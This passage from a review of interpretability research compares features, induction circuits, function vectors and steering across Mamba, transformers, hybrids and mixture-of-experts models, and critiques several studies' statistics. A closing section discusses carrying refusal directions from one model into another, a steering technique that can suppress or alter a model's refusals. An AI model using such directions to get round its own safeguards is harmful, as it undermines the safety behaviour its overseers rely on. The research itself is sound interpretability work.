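Individual features show the same pattern. For over 60% of Pythia's features, the best correlation with a Mamba feature was within 0.05 of the best correlation with a feature in the second Pythia model. More than half of the features had a correlation above 0.7 with a Mamba feature, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. One matched pair responds to the phrase "more or less", at layer 6 in Pythia and layer 12 in Mamba. Single neurons matched much less well, with an average correlation of 0.291, so the models have more directions in common than individual neurons.

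Some of this agreement probably comes from the shared tokenizer. The closest matches are mostly features for a single token, and the residual stream starts as the current token's vector, so any two models with the same tokenizer contain a direction for "in" before they do any processing. Agreement on more abstract features would be stronger evidence of shared features, but those had lower correlations, both with Mamba and with the second Pythia model.

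A feature with a low correlation may still exist in the other model, because two features can respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most. Most features with a best correlation below 0.2 had no clear meaning, so Wang and colleagues couldn't identify any feature that exists in only one architecture. The most promising candidates would be features that match well in the second Pythia model but poorly in Mamba.

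The results were similar for the 2.8-billion-parameter versions of both models and for a small RWKV model, though the RWKV correlations were slightly lower. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, from Mamba to Pythia, and found somewhat higher correlations. They attribute this to Mamba devoting a larger share of its layers to simple features. Mamba's first seven layers mostly match Pythia's first three, whereas proportional depth would predict six.

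A feature match between two models doesn't show that they use the feature in the same way. The same is true of the correlations that Ognev and colleagues found when they adapted SharedSAE to the hybrid Qwen3.5.

### Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m

A comparison from September 2026 reports much stronger agreement, but its statistic is difficult to interpret. Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, recorded only whether each feature was active at each of 10 million Wikipedia tokens, not how strongly. They compared features by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens where both are active divided by the number where at least one is:

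J = |m ∩ p| / |m ∪ p|

Here m and p are the sets of tokens on which a Mamba feature and a Pythia feature are active. For each of 12,288 Mamba features, Nagaraj and colleagues searched 32,768 Pythia features for the one with the highest J. This highest J was above 0.35 for 99.98% of the Mamba features, and they conclude that the two models have nearly identical representations.

But a J of 0.35 isn't a close match. If two features are each active on 700 tokens and share 400 of them, J is 400/1,000 = 0.4, yet each feature is active on 300 tokens where the other isn't. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold after seeing the scores, which ranged from 0.234 to 0.412. They had no baseline from random pairs, so the 99.98% doesn't show that the matches are better than chance.

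The narrow range is suspicious because single-token features should give values of J near 1. Both models have the same tokenizer, and Wang and colleagues found many near-perfect matches of that kind. One possible explanation is that the Mamba features are active very often. If a Mamba feature is active on 38% of all tokens and some Pythia feature is active on every token, their J is 0.38 whatever the two features stand for. A dictionary full of such features would give them all nearly the same score. One could test this by shifting one model's activity by a random number of tokens and searching for the best matches again.

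The models differ in size as well as architecture. Mamba-130m is wider than Pythia-70m and has four times as many layers. Nagaraj and colleagues took activations from what they call the midpoint of each model. Because layer numbers start at zero, these are the 13th of Mamba's 24 layers and the 4th of Pythia's 6, at relative depths of 0.54 and 0.67. The Pythia dictionary is also nearly three times as large as the Mamba dictionary, which gives each Mamba feature more candidates to match.

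The difference in dictionary size also weakens the study's most interesting observation. One of the three poorly matched Mamba features responds to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in foreign words, while its closest Pythia counterpart responds only to the line break after a time in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine unrelated formatting details. But a smaller dictionary would also combine them, because it has fewer features to divide the same content among, and a single pair of features isn't enough to distinguish the two causes.

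### Maps between five models

Feature matching depends on the quality of the SAEs. A more direct approach is to fit a linear map between two models' activations on some texts and check whether it also matches their activations on new ones. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (October 2026) did this in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* with Mamba-1.4B and four transformers of similar size: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B. They averaged each text's final-layer activations over all tokens, so they didn't need to align the tokenizers.

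For each of the 20 ordered pairs of models, a map was fitted on 128 short texts and tested on 32 others. R@1, the share of test texts whose correct match ranked first, ranged from 0.70 to 0.97, compared with 0.031 for guessing. Pairs with Mamba were not the weakest, and the best map connected Mamba with SmolLM2.

Gabriel and colleagues had first measured, without a map, how often two models agree on which other text is most similar to a given one. Mamba had looked like the outlier on this measure. On their first set of texts, pairs of transformers agreed 39% of the time and pairs with Mamba agreed 23% of the time. On a second set, the figures were 47% and 31%. Chance agreement was under 1%.

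Gabriel and colleagues suggest that Mamba's activations are rotated or scaled differently from the transformers'. Of the two, only unequal scaling would explain the change, since a rotation preserves the similarities within a model. This explanation fits their other experiment, in which they reduced each model's activations to 100 dimensions and allowed only rotations into a common space. The average R@1 rose to 0.91, but Mamba and Qwen became the weakest pair, at under 0.80 on the first set.

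The size of the maps limits what these results mean for tools. A map between two models of width 2,048 has about 4.2 million weights, far more than 128 texts can determine. The retrieval scores are still valid, since the test texts were not used to fit the map. But the coverage problem that Armstrong and colleagues measured is severe here, because the standard least-squares solution uses at most 128 of the 2,048 dimensions. Such a map can distinguish 32 texts and still discard the direction that a probe or steering vector depends on.

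Telling 32 texts apart is also an easy test. With rotations, R@1 was 0.99 at the embedding layer, before the models had done any processing, because the texts contain different words. In the middle layers, where researchers usually add steering vectors, the linear maps averaged only 0.56 to 0.67. The high scores come from the final layer, where all five models predict much the same next words.

### Mixture-of-experts models

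Mixture-of-experts models also depart from the standard transformer, but not through recurrence. Each feed-forward layer consists of several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, whereas a dense model uses all its weights on every token.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model. Both have five layers, use the same number of weights per token and were trained on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. A crosscoder on their third layers explained about 87% of the variance. Each crosscoder feature has two directions, one for each model. Judged by the lengths of these directions, 18,940 features (about 82%) were shared, 3,226 were specific to the dense model and 910 were specific to the mixture-of-experts model.

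The study gives a reason to doubt this percentage. For many of the features that counted as shared in a standard crosscoder, the directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers concluded that the crosscoder overstates what the models have in common, and then reserved a group of features that had to use the same direction in both models.

But we should expect a cosine near zero even for a feature that both models have. The two models started from separate random weights, so their coordinates are unrelated, like those of McCann's Pythia copies. Comparing the directions makes sense only after a fitted map puts them in the same coordinates. For the reserved features, the cosine near 1 follows from the requirement itself. The crosscoder may well overstate what the models share, since Jiralerspong and Bricken saw that bias in synthetic data, but these cosines aren't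 evidence of it. The researchers left interpreting the features to future work, so it is unclear what the 910 and 3,226 exclusive features represent.

### The induction circuit

Two models can represent the same concepts and still process them differently. The best-studied example is induction, which means completing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", the model should predict "Curie" next.

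A transformer does this with two attention heads (a head is one of several attention units that run in parallel in a layer). Mamba has no attention heads, but the short convolution in each layer mixes a token's input with those of the three tokens before it and passes the result to the recurrent state. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit in Mamba-130M and found that a single layer performs most of the computation. The table shows the steps in both models, assuming that each word is one token.

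| Token | Transformer | Mamba, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Marie | – | The convolution receives "Marie" |
| Curie | The first head copies "Marie" here, which marks this position as the one after "Marie" | The convolution receives "Curie", but the pair doesn't enter the state yet |
| won | – | The convolution combines "Marie" and "Curie", and the pair enters the state |
| (later words) | Attention keeps the vectors for "Curie" | The state carries the pair forward |
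| Marie | The second head finds the position after "Marie" and copies "Curie" | The layer retrieves "Curie" from the state |

Both models link "Curie" to the word before it and later use "Marie" to retrieve it, but Mamba stores the pair one token late, at "won" instead of "Curie". Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif.

The evidence comes from path patching, which replaces one component's value with its value from a changed text, such as one with "Smith" in place of "Curie", and measures how far the score for "Curie" falls. Wang and colleagues used random token sequences with 8 to 128 tokens between the two occurrences of the first word. The preprint gives the results:

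1. They replaced each layer's recurrent state just before the second "Marie". Layer 17, counting from zero, lowered the score by 8 to 10 points, and no other layer lowered it by more than 2.2.
2. They replaced what enters layer 17's state at each token. The score fell by 9 to 17 points at the token after "Curie", but by at most 0.01 at "Marie" and "Curie" themselves.
3. They replaced what enters the convolution. Now the tokens that mattered were "Marie" and "Curie", at 8 to 15 points, and the token after them had almost no effect.

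If the score for "Curie" falls by 9 points and the other scores stay the same, its odds fall by a factor of about 8,000. Layer 17's state had about as large an effect over 128 tokens as over 8, so this part of the state fades very little.

It isn't clear why Mamba stores the name one token late. When the convolution reaches "Curie", its window already contains "Marie", so the layer could store the pair immediately. The delay also appears in a second task, where a model should complete "Then, Brandon and Mark went to the hospital. Mark gave a computer to" with "Brandon". Each name entered Mamba's state at the token after it. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) reports the same shift in a larger model, Mamba-370m, where the convolution in layer 39 moves information about the names to the next position.

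Researchers often edit or read a fact at the last token of a name. If they applied this transformer method to the state in Mamba's layer 17, editing the state's input at that token would have almost no effect, and they could wrongly conclude that the layer isn't involved.

### How training can produce a different circuit

Wang and colleagues say that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested this more closely in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* by training small models from scratch on a recall task. Each input is a list of keys and values followed by one of the keys, and the model must return that key's value. For "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3.

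They changed the relevant key in the list, removing the information needed for the answer. They then restored the original activation of one token at the input to the second layer and measured the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the results in percent for models of width 256 and lists of 32 pairs. DeltaNet is a recurrent architecture that uses the delta rule, like the recurrent layers in Qwen3.5.

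| | Attention | Mamba | DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 100.0 | 90.3 | 84.8 |
| Key changed | 4.8 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Activation restored at the value | 100.0 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Activation restored at the final key | 4.3 | 90.3 | 84.7 |

In the attention model, the first layer stores the link between key and value at the value's position, and the second layer retrieves it. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the first layer does both, so the information is already at the final key when the second layer begins. Someone searching the residual stream at the value's position would therefore find the stored link only in the attention model.

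Arora and colleagues then examined Mamba's first layer. In nine of the ten models that learned the task to a useful degree, this layer moved the key's information to the next key in the list, which is the token after the value. This is the same off-by-one pattern, in models with different training and a different task. The convolution was essential for it. Mamba still learned the task when the convolution covered only two tokens, but failed completely when it covered one or when they removed it.

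Mamba can also learn a circuit more like a transformer's. In a second task, the keys and values came from a grammar and could be several tokens apart. Mamba without its convolution also learned this task, giving the correct answer an average probability of 93.4%. It stored the link between key and value at the value, where the next layer retrieved it. So the circuit depends on the task and small design details, as well as on whether the model is recurrent. But these are small models trained on artificial data, and a large language model may have several circuits for the same task.

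Whether Mamba and a transformer share an induction algorithm depends on how broadly one defines the algorithm. Both first link two tokens and then use one to retrieve the other, but they do so in different layers, at different tokens and with different components. Mohan and colleagues, whose circuit-similarity scores are hard to interpret, also report that Mamba needs longer contexts than transformers before induction appears, though they rely on earlier work for the transformer side of this comparison.

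Circuits can also differ between two transformers. Bhardia (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, studied how transformers with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters decide which of two numbers is larger. In the Qwen family, a small set of attention heads is mostly responsible for the decision. In other families, the relevant information appears much earlier and is spread over many components. A difference between one Mamba model and one transformer may therefore be unrelated to recurrence. Wang and colleagues used a second Pythia model to control for this in their feature comparison, but not in their circuit analysis.

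### Function vectors

Induction copies something from the text. Language models can also work out a task from examples, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a model continues with "Lima". In transformers, a few attention heads seem to carry a compact representation of the task. A function vector is the average output of such a head at the last token of prompts that demonstrate the task. For head h and n prompts p,

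v_h = (1/n) Σ a_h(p)

where a_h(p) is the head's output on prompt p.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, which the ACL conference's Findings series published in 2026, looked for function vectors in transformers, Mamba, Mamba-2 and two hybrids, all with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They treated the parts of a state-space layer as if they were attention heads, and did the following:

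1. Compute v_h for every head from prompts with ten correct examples.
2. Run the model on prompts whose examples have shuffled answers, so that they no longer show the task.
3. Replace one head's output with its v_h and measure how much the score of the correct answer rises.
4. Average this rise over prompts and tasks, and select the heads with the largest averages.
5. Add v_h to the outputs of the selected heads on prompts without any examples, and check whether the model now does the task.
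6. Separately, replace the selected heads' outputs with their average over all tasks, and check whether performance falls.

The fifth step tests whether the heads' outputs are enough to convey the task, and the sixth whether the model needs those heads.

Adding function vectors improved the performance of the transformers, Mamba and both hybrids on 17 tasks that draw on stored knowledge, such as naming capitals or translating words. On 16 tasks that require understanding a passage, such as classifying its sentiment, the gains were smaller and less consistent, and Qwen2.5-1.5B performed worse. The two kinds of task also mostly involved different heads.

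Mamba-2 was the exception, because adding its function vectors had hardly any effect. Like the other models, it learned from examples on the knowledge tasks, and removing its selected heads hurt it about as much as it hurt them. The selected heads therefore matter, but their average outputs don't seem to convey the task. Wang, Tse and Zhu suggest that Mamba-2 uses a different mechanism, perhaps because it divides each layer into many heads that are each too small to represent a task.

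Small heads can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.2-1B's function vectors work even though each of its heads outputs only 64 numbers, the same as a standard Mamba-2 head. The comparison between the two state-space models is also uneven, because the original Mamba has no separate heads and Wang, Tse and Zhu counted each of its layers as one head. Steering a tenth of the heads therefore changes the whole output of several layers in Mamba, but many small pieces of layer output in Mamba-2. They also steered whole layers, which is a fairer comparison, and Mamba's middle layers stood out in that test.

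Mamba-2 might spread its representation of the task over many heads whose combined output matters, or keep it in the recurrent state, where a vector added at the last token comes too late to affect how the model processed the examples. The models' training data also differ, so comparing one checkpoint of each can't establish the cause. A method that works on Mamba may fail on its direct successor, even when the two models behave similarly.

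In both hybrids, the function vectors were mainly in the attention heads. Zamba2-1.2B places an attention layer after every six Mamba-2 layers, while Hymba-1.5B runs attention and Mamba side by side in every layer. On the knowledge tasks, steering the attention heads clearly improved both models, but steering the Mamba parts helped only slightly. On the passage tasks, steering the Mamba parts made both models worse. In Hymba, steering attention alone helped less than steering both, so the Mamba parts still contribute.

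This result does not necessarily contradict Afendulev and colleagues' finding that instructions work mainly through the recurrent state of a hybrid, because the two experiments measure different things. A written instruction to answer in French describes the task directly, whereas a model has to infer the capital-city task by comparing several examples, which may favour attention. The function vectors also come from the last token of the prompt, where attention collects information from the earlier examples. Earlier recurrent layers may have helped prepare that information, as they did in Zeng and colleagues' dictionary experiments.

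### Directions carried across architectures

If models with different architectures represent a behaviour in corresponding ways, a direction from one should work in another after a suitable map. Bosco and Srinivasan found that refusal directions transferred across architectures affected the hybrid Zamba2 and, more weakly, RWKV-6, and had more effect on both than matched random directions. They mapped the directions with rotations because a more flexible map can produce the target model's direction by itself. However, in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found that a refusal direction from LLaDA, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds, had no reliable effect when applied directly to Llama-3.

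Shnaidman and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that the representation of refusal depends on the architecture. But they copied the direction without a map between the models' coordinates, so it would probably have failed even if both models represented refusal in the same way. LLaDA and Llama-3-8B have the same width, but their coordinates are unrelated. Copied steering vectors mostly failed even between McCann's Pythia models.

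A fairer test would first fit a map between LLaDA's and Llama-3's activations on ordinary text. LLaDA's attention also covers later tokens, so its activation in the middle of a sentence can reflect words that Llama-3 hasn't processed yet, even where the two tokenizers agree. Pairing activations from the last token of a prompt would avoid this problem.
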